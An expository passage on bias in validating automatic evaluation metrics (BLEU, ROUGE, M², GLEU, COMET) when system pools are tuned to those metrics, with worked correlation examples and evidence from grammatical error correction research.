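# Bias in validating evaluation metrics on the outputs of systems tuned to those metrics

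## How evaluation metrics are validated and where the circularity enters

An automatic evaluation metric scores the output of a text-producing system, such as a translation, a summary or a corrected sentence. Developers rely on metrics because human judges are too slow and expensive to evaluate every version of a system that changes daily. But a metric is useful only if its scores agree with human judgments. To validate a metric, a process also called meta-evaluation, researchers collect outputs from a set of systems (the system pool), ask people to judge them, score the same outputs with the metric, and measure how well the scores agree with the judgments.

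Developers of the systems in the pool have usually worked with existing metrics and kept the changes that raised the scores. The outputs that people judge may then be a biased sample of what systems could produce, and the measured agreement may hold only for that sample. Choshen and Abend (2018) made this case for the task of correcting learners' sentences in *Automatic Metric Validation for Grammatical Error Correction*. Developers of translation and summarisation systems work in much the same way, so the concern extends to those fields too.

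### What the metrics compute

Word-overlap metrics compare an output with one or more correct versions written by people, called references. BLEU, for many years the standard in machine translation, finds the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in a reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then averages the four shares and lowers the result for outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the standard in summarisation, mainly does the reverse, finding the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. These counts can miss large differences in quality. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) calculated that the fragments of one 18-token translation could be arranged in at least 40,320 orders, most of them gibberish, without lowering its BLEU score.

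Edit-based metrics dominate grammatical error correction. As Bryant, Qorib and colleagues explain in *Grammatical Error Correction* (2023), the M² scorer lists the changes that a system made to a sentence and checks them against an annotator's changes. Precision *P* is the share of the system's changes that match the annotator's, and recall *R* is the share of the annotator's changes that the system found. The usual score gives precision twice the weight of recall:

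$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

Under this weighting, a cautious system with *P* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.2 scores 0.50, while a bolder one with *P* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.8 scores 0.44, although it corrects four times as many errors.

Trained neural metrics replace counting with a network that has learned to predict human ratings. COMET does this for translation and SOME for grammatical error correction. SOME was trained on ratings of the outputs of five recent systems. The choice of systems can affect both how such a metric is trained and how it performs in validation.

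A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the task, the output and a rating scale in a prompt and returns a number. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared 18 configurations of such judges, all using OpenAI models, with 14 older metrics in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. They validated the judges by the same procedure used to validate BLEU.

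### One validation from start to finish

The CoNLL-2014 shared task, a competition in grammatical error correction, produced outputs from a dozen systems that had all processed the same learner essays. In 2015 two research groups independently used these outputs, adding the uncorrected text as a thirteenth entry. According to Bryant and colleagues, judges saw five randomly chosen versions of a sentence at a time and ranked them, with ties allowed. Each ranking of five versions yields ten pairwise comparisons, from which the researchers inferred an overall ranking of the systems. They then scored the systems with each metric and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the judges.

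A toy example with four systems is enough to show the arithmetic.

| System | Mean human rating | Metric score | Human rank | Metric rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 70 | 44 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 50 | 31 | 4 | 4 |

Pearson's *r* measures how close the pairs of ratings and scores come to a straight line, so the size of the gaps between systems counts. Here it is 0.82. Spearman's *ρ* is the same calculation on the ranks alone and gives 0.80. Kendall's *τ* works on pairs of systems. Four systems form six pairs, and the metric puts one of them (A and B) in the wrong order. Without ties,

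$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2 \times \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}} = 1 - \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.67.$$

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here five out of six, or 0.83. It is useful because developers usually want to know which of two systems is better.

All this is system-level validation, in which each system contributes one average rating and one average score. Segment-level validation compares ratings and scores for single outputs. Researchers can pool all outputs and compute one correlation, or compute a correlation across the systems' outputs for each input and then average over inputs. Gao and colleagues found that different combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient rank the same metrics differently. Amigó, Giménez and colleagues (2009), in *The Contribution of Linguistic Features to Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation*, found a negative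 correlation (Pearson, −0.44) between translation metrics' performance at system level and at segment level.

System-level validation also rests on few data points. Gao and colleagues say it usually covers between a few and a few dozen systems, compared with tens to thousands of inputs. Amigó and colleagues took the ten metrics that did best on a Chinese-to-English test and compared their ranking there with their ranking on an Arabic-to-English test from the same year. The two rankings correlated at only 0.26. Human judgments are noisy as well. Choshen and Abend recomputed the 2015 comparisons, in which two groups had judged the same systems on different samples of sentences. GLEU, a relative of BLEU for grammatical error correction, had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with one group's rankings and 0.76 with the other's. The correlations for BLEU were 0.46 and −0.13.

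More judgments would reduce this noise but would not correct for an unrepresentative pool of systems, because further ratings of the same systems provide no information about the ones left out. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) treats people as unbiased but highly variable estimators of quality, and metrics as biased but less variable ones. Even if human judges are as unbiased as this assumes, the selection of outputs they rate remains a separate problem.

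### The argument in six steps

Choshen and Abend state the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. A metric gives more credit to some valid behaviours than to others.
2. Developers adjust their systems to the available metrics, through training, through the choice among candidate outputs, or by keeping only the changes that raise the score.
3. The outputs of different systems come to share the tendencies that the metrics favour.
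4. People can judge only outputs that some system has produced.
5. The agreement between metric and people on those outputs can therefore differ from their agreement on a wider range of outputs.
6. Researchers adopt the metric on the strength of that agreement, developers tune the next systems to it, and the process returns to step 2.

Step 4 is true by the design of the procedure. Step 5 holds on statistical grounds as long as it claims only that the coefficient can differ in other samples, since a coefficient describes the sample it was computed from. Showing whether it does differ, in which direction and by how much, requires evidence, as do the remaining steps.

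The evidence for step 1 is good. Choshen and Abend measured how scores change after a single valid correction to a sentence, and found that GLEU fell on average for 22 of 27 types of correction. In a 2007 summarisation competition, 17 of 32 systems ended their summaries in the middle of a sentence. Conroy and Dang (2008) report in *Mind the Gap* that judges gave these systems significantly lower marks for content than the 15 that finished their sentences (2.46 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). The difference in ROUGE was not statistically significant, so a developer who watched only ROUGE had little reason to fix the fault.

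Step 2 is hardly in dispute, since developers describe the practice themselves. Och's *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003) presents a method for setting a translation system's internal weights to get the best value on a chosen metric, and translation researchers routinely used this method with BLEU for years.

Step 3 is harder to establish. According to earlier work that Choshen and Abend cite, correction systems of the period made roughly a tenth as many changes as human correctors. Tuning to a score that favours precision would be expected to have this effect. But the score favours precision because researchers already thought a false correction worse than a missed one, and developers who held that view might have built cautious systems without any metric. Common training data and architectures also make outputs alike, so similarity within a pool is weak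 evidence that tuning produced it. The bias in step 5 does not depend on the cause, because a pool of uniformly cautious systems is a narrow sample either way. The cause does affect whether there is a loop, and therefore whether to expect the problem to recur with each new metric.

As for step 6, Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2011), in *Corroborating Text Evaluation Results with Heterogeneous Measures*, asked why developers stayed with BLEU and ROUGE when dozens of more refined metrics existed. They answer that a common metric makes results comparable with published ones, and that the advantages of new metrics are hard to demonstrate by correlation with human judgments. The argument offers one possible explanation for this difficulty. If a new metric's strength is recognising good outputs of a kind that no system in the pool produces, validating it on that pool cannot reveal that strength.

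The problem is a selection effect inside a feedback loop, so "circular" is a slightly strong word for it. The human judgments come from outside the loop, and a bad metric can and sometimes does fail validation. The bias also need not always favor the metric. A pool without the outputs that a metric misjudges will make the metric look better than it is, but if all the systems in the pool score about the same, the metric's measured agreement with human judgments may drop because there are few clear differences to rank correctly.

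### Earlier statements

Choshen and Abend write that they "revisit" the argument but name no earlier author there, and they may mean their own introduction, which warns that systems can share biases. The closest early statement in translation research came twelve years before, from Callison-Burch and colleagues. They examined seven entries in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation. Six were fully automatic systems of the same statistical type, trained on the same parallel texts, and most were tuned to BLEU. For the seventh, English speakers who knew no Arabic chose among machine translations of phrases and edited the result. Judges ranked this entry first, but it came sixth by BLEU score. Among the six automatic systems, BLEU agreed well with ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved (*R*², the square of Pearson's *r*, was 0.87). With the seventh included, *R*² fell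 to 0.14.

Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU may be valid only among sufficiently similar systems. The case fits the argument but does not isolate the cause, because the odd entry differed from the others in several ways, including human editing, and because one point in seven can change a correlation substantially. Their closing remark is closer to step 6. They suggested that earlier attempts to add word-sense and syntactic information to translation systems, which had produced no gain in BLEU, might "deserve a second look". If developers drop whatever fails to raise a metric, the methods that could have exposed its weaknesses never enter the pool.

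### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Tuning to a metric can cause score inflation, in which a system scores higher than its quality, as judged by humans, warrants. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024), by the organisers of the main annual translation competition, warns that systems which used COMET or a similar metric during training will get "artificially higher scores". In the toy table, suppose that B's developers used the metric to choose its outputs, and that B would otherwise have scored 36 with the same human rating. The eight extra points are inflation, and they put B ahead of A, which lowers *τ* from 1 to 0.67. If all four systems had gained eight points in this way, every score would be inflated but *τ* would still be 1.

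Something similar happened in summarisation. Conroy and Dang report that between 2005 and 2007 the best systems reached the ROUGE scores of human writers, while judges continued to rate every system significantly below the humans for content. Yet ROUGE still correlated strongly with the judges' ratings among the systems. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) attributes the rise in scores to optimisation for ROUGE. Part of the gap between humans and systems in the judges' ratings arose because some judges were rating summaries they had written themselves, and rated those higher.

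Validation bias occurs when a metric's measured agreement with people differs from what a suitable sample of outputs would show. It affects how much people trust the metric, and it can occur without inflating any system's score. For example, a metric may order a dozen cautious correction systems well and become generally trusted, though nobody has checked how it would order bold ones. In the toy table with B at 36, *τ* is 1. Adding a fifth system that people rate at 90 and the metric rates at 20 puts four of the ten pairs in the wrong order and lowers *τ* to 0.2.

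A soundly validated metric can also lose its validity later, when developers tune their systems to it and the outputs change. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the use of the same or related metrics in both tuning and evaluation metric interference, and report that the metric's estimates of quality then correlate less well with human judgments. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the extent of the damage depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. If very large discrepancies are common enough (a long-tailed distribution), optimising the measure can end up harming the goal.

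Many metrics count as "related" under the definition of interference. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo, Peyrard et al., 2022) compared how metrics rank systems and found that automatic metrics, old and new, resemble one another much more than they resemble human judges. A team that tunes its system to one metric and reports results on another may therefore have a less independent evaluation than the metrics' different names suggest.

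## How the choice of systems changes a metric's measured correlation

The correlation between a metric and human judgments depends partly on how the systems in the pool differ from one another. This follows from the definition of correlation, and a small model shows how large the effect can be and whether it can raise or lower the correlation.

### A model with three features

Describe each system by a list of features, *x*. For a system that corrects learners' sentences, these might be how many plain errors it fixes, how well it rewords awkward phrases, and so on. Suppose that people's average rating of a system is a weighted sum of its features, with weights *a*, and that the metric's score is a weighted sum of the same features, with weights *b*. Let *S* be the covariance matrix of the features across the pool. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, which is large if the systems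 differ a lot in that respect and zero if they are all alike. The other entries are covariances, which are positive for two features that tend to be high in the same systems. Pearson's correlation between ratings and scores is then

$$r = \frac{a^\top S\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top S\, a \;\cdot\; b^\top S\, b}}$$

The numerator is the covariance of ratings and scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. *S* appears in all three terms, so the same metric and the same judges can produce different correlations on different pools, even without measurement error. The exception is a metric whose weights are proportional to people's, which correlates perfectly in any pool. The formula does not include the features' average levels, so a fault that every system shares to the same degree has no effect on *r*.

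This example uses invented numbers. Correction systems have three uncorrelated features: fixing plain errors, rewording awkward phrases, and using stock phrases that happen to be common in the references. People value the first two equally and are indifferent to the third, so *a* = (1, 1, 0). Fixing errors and using stock phrases raise the metric's score, while rewording lowers it because it departs from the references, so *b* = (1, −0.5, 1). If the systems have a variance of 1 in both fixing errors and rewording, and don't vary in stock phrases, the covariance of ratings and scores is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The ratings have variance 2 and the scores 1.25, so *r* is 0.5/√2.5, or about 0.32.

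| Pool | Variances (errors, rewording, stock phrases) | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Systems differ in fixing errors and in rewording | 1, 1, 0 | 0.32 |
| Nearly all systems neglect rewording | 1, 0.04, 0 | 0.96 |
| The same, but some also exploit stock phrases | 1, 0.04, 1 | 0.68 |

In the second pool, developers have noticed that the metric penalizes rewording, and nearly all of them have stopped their systems from rewording. The correlation rises to 0.96, although the metric still wrongly penalizes rewording as much as before. In the third pool, some developers have also discovered that the metric rewards stock phrases, and the correlation falls to 0.68.

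A metric's fault is therefore hidden when all the systems neglect the same feature and exposed when they exploit a feature unevenly. Tuning can cause both, so the bias has no fixed direction. Shared neglect hides the fault because it makes the systems uniform. If every system reworded equally well, rewording would also have no variance, and *r* would be 1. The correlation can also change sign. With a variance of 3 for rewording in the first pool, *r* is −0.19. Choshen and Abend found similar reversals for several real metrics when they replaced system outputs with constructed corrections.

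Direct evidence supports the model's main premise, that systems with the same score can differ in quality, although real metrics are not weighted sums. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examined XCOMET, the neural metric that agreed best with people in a 2023 translation competition. Experts had marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and the marks were converted to negative ratings, with higher being better. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average rating of −5.2 for the system people rated highest and −10.2 for the one they rated lowest. Von Däniken and colleagues then fitted one curve from scores to ratings for all 15 systems together and a separate curve for each system. Comparing the curves showed that XCOMET underrated one system by 0.8 points and overrated another by 2.0. The average ratings of the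 best and worst systems were only 4.5 points apart.

### Outliers

The covariances in *S* also affect *r*. One system that is bad at everything makes the features covary positively across the pool. In the first pool of the illustration, a covariance of 0.8 between fixing errors and rewording raises *r* from 0.32 to 0.71. The metric still penalises rewording, but the systems that reword well now also fix more errors, so they still score high.

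*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) measured how much outlier systems change a metric's correlation with human ratings. It took the 2019 results of the main translation competition, removed every system whose human rating was unusually far from the median, and recomputed the correlations. For English to German, this removed two of the 22 systems, and the correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source sentence instead of a reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. For English to Kazakh, the correlation for BLEU fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Removing the outliers also widened the English to German gap between BLEU and YiSi-1, a stronger metric that does use references. Their correlations were 0.97 and 0.99 with the outliers, and 0.81 and 0.92 without them.

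Removing an outlier can also raise the correlation. Most metrics overrated the one outlier in the Gujarati-to-English pool, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97 and YiSi-2's from −0.57 to 0.82. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers, because a metric's large error on one system is evidence about the metric.

BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, yet its correlation with human judgments for translation between English and German differed in every year from 2006 to 2016. The low values before 2013 may be due to strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores. By 2016 few such systems were left, and most statistical systems were better. In the model's terms, *b* stayed the same while *S* changed. However, the judging methods also changed over those years.

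### Narrow ranges and selection on a score

If a pool contains only systems of similar quality, the correlation usually falls. Statisticians call this range restriction. The metric's errors stay as large as before, but the differences it has to detect are smaller. Suppose a metric correlates with people at *r* in a wide pool, and a narrower pool, chosen by metric score, has only a fraction *k* of the wide pool's standard deviation in those scores. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation in the narrow pool is

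$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

Halving the spread takes a correlation of 0.90 down to 0.72, and quartering it takes it down to 0.46.

The range of scores matters for the common claim that metrics fail on the best systems. In summarisation, Peyrard had found that metrics disagree about high-scoring summaries. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the analysis with hundreds of generated summaries per document, divided into bottom, middle and top thirds by score. On one dataset, Kendall's *τ* between ROUGE-2 (which counts shared word pairs) and BERTScore (which compares words by their representations in a neural network) was 0.66 over the full range, but 0.24 in the bottom third, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 in the top. The metrics disagreed more within each third because the range was narrower, and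 the disagreement was no worse at the top. Because these figures compare metrics with each other rather than with human judgements, they show the statistical effect of narrowing the range but not which metric is right.

For translation, Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations within a window of four or eight systems, which they moved from the worst systems to the best. They found no consistent trend with quality either, and the correlations for windows of four were extremely unstable. On German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 on the top four. The XCOMET averages that von Däniken and colleagues publish similarly give a correlation of 0.93 over all 15 systems, 0.91 over the best 11 and −0.80 over the worst four. Four points are too few to establish much, but the high overall correlation is plainly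 a poor guide to how XCOMET orders the weakest systems.

Selection on a combined score can also make its components negatively correlated and weaken a component's correlation with the outcome. In *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) simulated university admissions for 1,000 applicants with two unrelated qualifications, a test score and a school grade, and admitted the 20% with the highest sum. The correlation between the two qualifications was 0.01 among applicants but −0.71 among those admitted, because anyone admitted with a low test score must have had a high grade. The correlation between test score and later success fell from 0.57 among applicants to 0.37 among those admitted.

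Part of that fall comes from range restriction, but Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, show that the negative correlation between qualifications also lowers the correlation, even where the admitted group covers nearly the full range of test scores. They give the example of basketball, where short players get into the NBA only if they are exceptionally good at something else. Among 540 NBA players, with heights from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches, height had no significant correlation with success.

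Something similar should happen to a system pool if developers release only versions with a high total score. A version can reach that score by fixing errors well or by exploiting stock phrases, so the two will tend to be negatively correlated among released systems. In the third pool of the illustration, a covariance of −0.7 between these two features lowers *r* from 0.68 to 0.35. Here selection makes the metric look worse than it would on an unselected pool. This may be one reason why a language-model judge in retrieval experiments agreed less with people about systems that used such a judge to rerank their results.

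Admissions researchers can correct for selection because every applicant has taken the test. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance*, for example, applies Lawley's correction to medical students, starting from the covariance matrix of all the applicants. The equivalent for metrics would be the covariance matrix of all the system versions that developers tried, including the ones they discarded, but nobody collects the data for it. Such corrections also assume that the relation seen among the selected holds among the rest. That assumption is in dispute when a metric is suspected of misjudging the kinds of output that developers have abandoned.

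### Why more ratings do not remove the bias

A correlation of 0.90 from 12 systems is a rough estimate. The standard 95% interval, due to Fisher, is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of systems. For *r* = 0.90 and *n* = 12 it runs from about 0.67 to 0.97. Collecting more human ratings of the same 12 systems makes each average more precise but leaves *n* at 12. Adding systems does narrow the interval, to between 0.85 and 0.93 with 100 systems if *r* stays at 0.90. But if the new systems resemble the old ones, the interval closes in on the correlation for that kind of system. In the second pool of the illustration, that is 0.96. No quantity of further data from the same source would bring the estimate closer to the 0.32 of the first pool.

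To get more systems for comparing metrics, Graham and Liu (2016), in *Achieving Accurate Conclusions in Evaluation of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics*, built 10,000 hybrids from 12 Spanish-to-English systems, each taking some sentences from one system and the rest from another. The hybrids needed no new judgments because people had rated every translation separately. The 95% interval for the difference in correlation between the best metric and the runner-up shrank from [−0.019, 0.155] with the original systems to [0.028, 0.030] with the hybrids, and Graham and Liu could rank almost all of the 15 metrics with statistical confidence.

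However, every correlation changed by less than 0.05, and BLEU's rose only from 0.741 to 0.744. Small changes are expected under the model because a hybrid that takes about half its sentences from each of two systems has features roughly midway between theirs. The covariance matrix of the hybrids is therefore roughly the original *S* multiplied by a constant, which cancels out of the formula. The 10,000 hybrids contain only translations that the 12 systems produced, so the very precise estimates they give apply only to that pool.

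A confidence interval for a metric's correlation can be too narrow if it treats the systems as fixed. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, split the systems and documents of three summarisation datasets into random halves, computed a 95% interval on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation found on the other. Intervals that allowed for variation in the documents but not the systems contained it only 58 to 70% of the time, compared with 82 to 98% for intervals that allowed for both. This is an easy test, because random halves of one dataset contain the same kinds of system. Neither interval allows for a change in how developers build systems.

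Wei and Jia count the pairs of systems that a metric ranks differently from the human ratings, and divide this error into noise, variance and bias. Noise arises because the human ratings are finite in number and sometimes rank the wrong system higher. Variance arises because the metric's ranking would change with a different set of test sentences. Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited ratings and test sentences. They estimated each part by resampling the data thousands of times, using 1,324 pairs of translation systems and 136 pairs of summarisation systems.

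| Metric and task | Observed error | From noise | From bias | From variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, translation | 0.102 | 0.003 | 0.086 | 0.013 |
| BLEU, translation | 0.141 | 0.008 | 0.127 | 0.007 |
| ROUGE, summarisation | 0.296 | −0.006 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

Bias makes up 84% of BERTScore's error on translation and nearly all of ROUGE's on summarisation, so larger test sets would barely improve these metrics. A contribution to the error can be negative because a random error occasionally cancels a systematic one.

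Bias in this sense is a property of a metric on a given pool, whereas validation bias is a difference between pools. The two are connected because Wei and Jia's figure of 0.086 is an average over the pairs of systems that entered four years of competitions, so it would change with the entrants. It also depends on the judges and the question they are asked. The analysis takes the average human rating as the truth, but Wei and Jia point out that professional linguists and crowdworkers score translations differently, and that asking about grammaticality instead of meaning changes the ranking of systems. In the model, changing the panel or the question changes the weights *a*.

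### Which systems a validation should represent

Whether a validation is biased depends on what it is supposed to represent. The obvious choice is today's systems, and Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) argue for it in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*. Most validations of English correction metrics still used judgments of the 2014 competition systems, long after neural networks had replaced them. The newer systems make more changes to a sentence, so a correlation computed on the old ones may not apply to them. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore collected new judgments of 12 recent systems, including GPT-3.5, and of two sets of human corrections.

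This also suggests a reply to Choshen and Abend. People use metrics on the outputs of today's systems, which are tuned. If all of these systems neglect rewording, a metric's errors in scoring rewording do no harm when it ranks them. Then 0.96 is the correct figure for that use, and a lower correlation on outputs that nobody produces would be irrelevant.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) finds that metrics correlate less well with human judgments when the systems compared have similar metric scores. This matters because researchers seldom compare a good system with a bad one. In the summarisation papers surveyed, the average reported improvement on a standard news dataset was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. Across all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1's Kendall's *τ* was 0.45 with one set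 of human judgments and 0.73 with another. Across pairs no more than 0.5 points apart, it was 0.08 and 0.0, which is close to chance. BERTScore's *τ* with the first set fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the closest fifth of pairs.

Some fall was to be expected, since choosing close pairs restricts the range. The figures are also uncertain, because a fifth of the pairs among 16 systems is only 24 pairs, and human ratings are least reliable where systems are close. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a difference of one point on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgments, even from annotators who made no errors. Still, if validation should match how metrics are used, close pairs are the relevant comparisons, and the usual all-pairs figure overstates how well the metric performs.

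The reply also leaves out developers' use of metrics to decide which changes to keep. The changes that matter most are those that make a system behave unlike existing ones. In the illustration, each unit of improvement in a system's rewording raises its human rating by one point and lowers its metric score by half a point. A developer who made this improvement would probably drop it, and the published correlation of 0.96 would give no reason to doubt the decision. For this use, the relevant outputs are those that today's systems could produce after a modification, a wider population than their current outputs.

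Future systems are a second candidate. Deutsch and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers almost always apply a metric to systems other than the ones used to validate it, and assume that the new systems are similar. BLEU's history shows that this assumption can fail when one type of system replaces another, even if nobody tunes to a new metric. Tuning weakens the assumption further, because the metric then helps determine what the next systems are like. Nobody can sample systems that do not exist yet, so the nearest substitute is to tune some systems to the metric and have people judge the results.

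The third candidate is all plausible outputs, whether or not any system produces them. Choshen and Abend favour this, and propose covering "an inclusive space of corrections" built from human annotations. This brings neglected behaviours into the sample, which then tests how a metric handles them. But plausible outputs have no natural frequencies, so someone has to decide how often each kind appears, and that decision fixes *S* just as the choice of systems does. Any constructed space is also incomplete. Kobayashi and colleagues object that corrections built from human edits leave out errors that only machines make. A metric that overlooks those errors could do well on such a sample.

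The right systems for testing a metric depend on how it will be used. For ranking the entries in this year's competition, a sample of this year's systems is appropriate, preferably with separate results for closely matched pairs. For judging new methods or serving as a training target, researchers need to test the metric on outputs that this year's systems do not produce, because a high correlation in the competition is weak evidence of how it will perform on them. The best metric also depends on the kind of text. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) recommends ROUGE-2 for one news dataset and JS-2 for an older set of summarisation tasks, because neither metric was best on both.

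## Grammatical error correction: testing metrics without system outputs

Grammatical error correction also covers spelling, punctuation and word choice. Most errors have several good corrections. In an example from Bryant and colleagues, "I like kiss you" can become "I like kissing you" or "I like to kiss you". Few test sets list more than one correction, so a metric that compares outputs with a few annotators' corrections can count a good correction as a mistake.

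Choshen and Abend argue that this weakness gives developers a reason to build systems that make few changes to the text. To test grammatical error correction (GEC) metrics without the outputs of such systems, they built MAEGE (Methodology for Automatic Evaluation of GEC Evaluation). It uses sentences partly corrected with annotators' edits.

### How M² and GLEU treat a valid correction

Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, illustrate M² with a learner's sentence that begins "There is no a doubt, tracking system has brought many benefits". The annotator deleted "a", changed "system" to "systems", and changed "has" to "have". A system that only deletes "a" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F₀.₅ is 0.71.

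Now suppose a second system also deletes "a" but writes "the tracking system has". Its sentence has no errors left. But only one of its two changes matches the annotator's, so precision drops to 1/2 and F₀.₅ to 0.45, which is lower than the score of the first system, even though that system left an error in place.

GLEU counts word sequences, as BLEU does, but also uses the learner's sentence. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, give the score for sequences of *n* words as

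$$p_n = \frac{N(H,R) - \big[N(H,S) - N(H,S,R)\big]}{N(H)}$$

Here *H* is the output, *R* the reference and *S* the uncorrected source sentence. *N* counts the sequences that the listed texts share. The bracket counts sequences that the system kept from the source but that are not in the reference. The rest of the calculation follows BLEU.

In "Nothing is absolute right or wrong.", the annotator changed "absolute" to "absolutely". The sentence has seven tokens, counting the full stop. If a system changes nothing, six single words match the reference and GLEU deducts one for keeping "absolute", which gives 5/7. A system that writes "entirely" instead also has six matches but no deduction, so it gets 6/7. GLEU thus gives partial credit for a different wording when the reference changes the same word. But a valid change to a word that the references leave alone loses a match without earning any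 credit.

### Why missing references encourage caution

Scores in the 2014 competition depended heavily on which corrections the references contained. After the organisers released the annotations, teams had four days to propose alternative corrections. Three teams did, and the same annotators judged their proposals. Adding the alternatives raised every team's F₀.₅, with the University of Macau's rising from 25.4% to 34.9%. The joint entry from Columbia and Illinois had trailed Cambridge by 36.8% to 37.3% but now led by 45.6% to 43.6%, although neither team had changed its output.

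*Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (Choshen and Abend, 2018), a companion to their validation paper, estimates how many valid corrections a sentence has. Choshen and Abend asked crowdworkers to correct 52 short sentences from the competition's test set, making changes only where necessary. They then used a statistical method from genetics to estimate how many corrections they had missed. The estimated total averaged about 1,351 corrections per sentence. Only one or two per sentence were common enough that at least one corrector in ten would choose each, and these made up 37% of what correctors would write. The rare corrections are mostly genuine, as other workers who judged them accepted 78% of even the rarest ones.

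The next step was to score an imaginary perfect system, which corrects each sentence by drawing at random from what human correctors would write. With two references, as in the competition, its F₀.₅ is only 0.42. Even with 20 references, its output exactly matches one of them only about half the time. Two real systems from 2016 scored higher on the competition's test set. The comparison is loose, because the 0.42 comes from short sentences and crowdworkers' corrections. But the competition's annotators scored about as low on the full test set, getting 0.45 and 0.39 when scored against each other.

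These numbers create an incentive. Suppose a system suspects an error in a phrase. Let *p*<sub>detect</sub> be the probability that the phrase really is wrong, *p*<sub>correct</sub> the probability that the system's correction is valid, and *p*<sub>coverage</sub> the probability that a valid correction appears among the references. If the metric rewards any phrase that matches a reference, leaving the phrase alone pays whenever

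$$p_{\text{correct}} \cdot p_{\text{coverage}} < 1 - p_{\text{detect}}$$

With invented values of 0.7 for detection and 0.6 for correction, correcting the phrase is better for the learner because the result is valid 60% of the time, compared with 30% if the phrase is left unchanged. But at a coverage of 0.4, the metric rewards the correction only 24% of the time, so the system scores higher by leaving the phrase unchanged.

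If a system makes *E* changes, the annotator made *G*, and *T* of the system's changes match the annotator's, F₀.₅ equals 1.25*T* / (0.25*G* + *E*). One more change, with probability *q* of matching, raises the expected score only if *q* is greater than 0.8 times the current score. For a system at 0.40 the threshold is 0.32, so the correction in the example, with *q* = 0.24, would lower the expected score. But a system that changes nothing scores zero, and at a score of 0.10 any change with more than an 8% chance of matching helps. Tuning to M² should therefore produce systems that still make changes but leave an error alone when it has many possible corrections.

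The outputs of the period fit this description. One learner wrote "This is especially to people who are overseas." One annotator changed it to "especially true for people" and the other to "especially relevant to people". No system supplied the missing word. Three systems replaced "to" with "for", one wrote "peoples", one added "the", and the rest left the sentence unchanged. Across all error types, systems attempted the smallest share of corrections where many wordings are possible, such as replacing a verb or a noun, and came closest to human rates on spelling, plurals and articles. The frequency of an error type did not explain this pattern, but difficulty might, since errors with many possible corrections are probably also harder to correct.

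An experiment in the companion paper avoids the problem of difficulty. Choshen and Abend took one system's 100 best candidates for each sentence and selected the one with the highest F₀.₅ when scored against one to ten references. With more references, the selected sentences changed more words. The system and its candidates stayed the same, so the extra changes were due to the added references. When the same procedure was applied to a neural text simplification system, the number of sentences left unchanged fell from 50 with one reference to 29 with eight. This is the best evidence in the two papers that tuning to a metric makes outputs more cautious, though the experiment tested only how outputs are selected, not how a system is trained.

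### Systems that developers tuned to M² or GLEU

According to Ng and colleagues, three of the twelve teams whose outputs people later ranked set their translation systems' weights to maximise F₀.₅: Adam Mickiewicz University, the University of Macau and the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay. The Bombay team's paper is titled *Tuning a Grammar Correction System for Increased Precision* (Kunchukuttan, Chaudhury and Bhattacharyya, 2014). The team's system made only 1.4% of the annotators' changes.

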